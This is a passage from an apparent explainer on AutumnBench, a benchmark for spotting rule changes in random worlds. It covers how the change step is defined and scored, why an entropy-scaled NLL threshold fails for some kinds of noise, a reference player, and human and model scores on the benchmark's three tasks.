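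The benchmark defines that step as the first time t at which

P(o₀, …, o_t | actions) = 0 under the old rules,

where o₀ to o_t are the observations so far. In other words, a change counts only when something happens that could not have happened before. Naming the exact step or the one before it earns full marks, and any earlier answer earns nothing. Credit for later answers declines smoothly, to about 0.71 at twice the correct time, and never falls below about 0.2.

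This definition avoids the noise problem because static can't produce an impossible observation. Each possible picture on a screen of 200 random black and white pixels has probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is tiny but above zero, so no frame of static counts as a change. The definition also makes the correct answer exact, with no need to choose how much evidence is enough.

However, the definition leaves out every change that only makes some outcomes more or less likely. If a door used to stick on one push in ten and now sticks every time, the change doesn't count, because any sequence of outcomes was already possible. The stop wouldn't count either, since a normal distribution allows any opening, nor would a television that froze on one picture. Of the four conditions, AutumnBench can test the unchanged room and some rule changes beside noise, but not a change in the noise level or most changes inside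 the noise.

A learned model rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero, so the detector needs a threshold. Warrier and colleagues propose flagging the first step at which the NLL exceeds κ times the entropy of the model's prediction, with κ tuned on separate data. This rule adjusts for noise by multiplying the entropy by κ, whereas the earlier correction subtracts the entropy. For the television that shows one of 32 pictures at random, the NLL always equals the entropy, so any κ above 1 prevents false alarms.

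One κ doesn't suit every kind of randomness, though. The door that sticks on one push in ten has an entropy of 0.33 nats, and each ordinary sticking has an NLL of 2.30, about seven times the entropy. Raising κ above that ratio would prevent these false alarms, but the television would then have to show something with a probability below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to count as changed. The rule also fails for continuous readings, whose entropy can be negative. The ordinary door has an entropy of −0.88 nats, so a κ of 2 would put the threshold at −1.77, below the lowest NLL the door can have, and every push would raise an alarm.

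Warrier and colleagues also built a reference player that could run each world's true program. To detect a change, it ran the original and the changed program with the same random actions and looked for the first difference. It did this 10,000 times per task but still scored well below people on all three tasks in the benchmark. One likely reason is that two runs of a random world differ by chance even under the same rules, so a player that compares sampled outcomes mistakes noise for change. Checking whether the old rules could have produced the observation avoids this.

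The human baseline was 90.2% over all three tasks: change detection, predicting hidden parts of a picture, and planning. It uses the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, so it represents an engaged player rather than an average one. OpenAI's o3 scored 27.5%, the best of the first five models tested. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 39.9% overall but only 19.8% on change detection, its weakest task. Current models may do considerably better, because Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest and each model had only one attempt per problem.

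Part of the gap may come from exploration. Many changes take effect only after a particular action. A player that acted at random triggered them within 1,000 steps about 80% of the time, but never did in two worlds. People also reset the worlds more often than the first five models did and tended to repeat the same actions afterwards, which is a good way to find out whether an outcome varies by chance.
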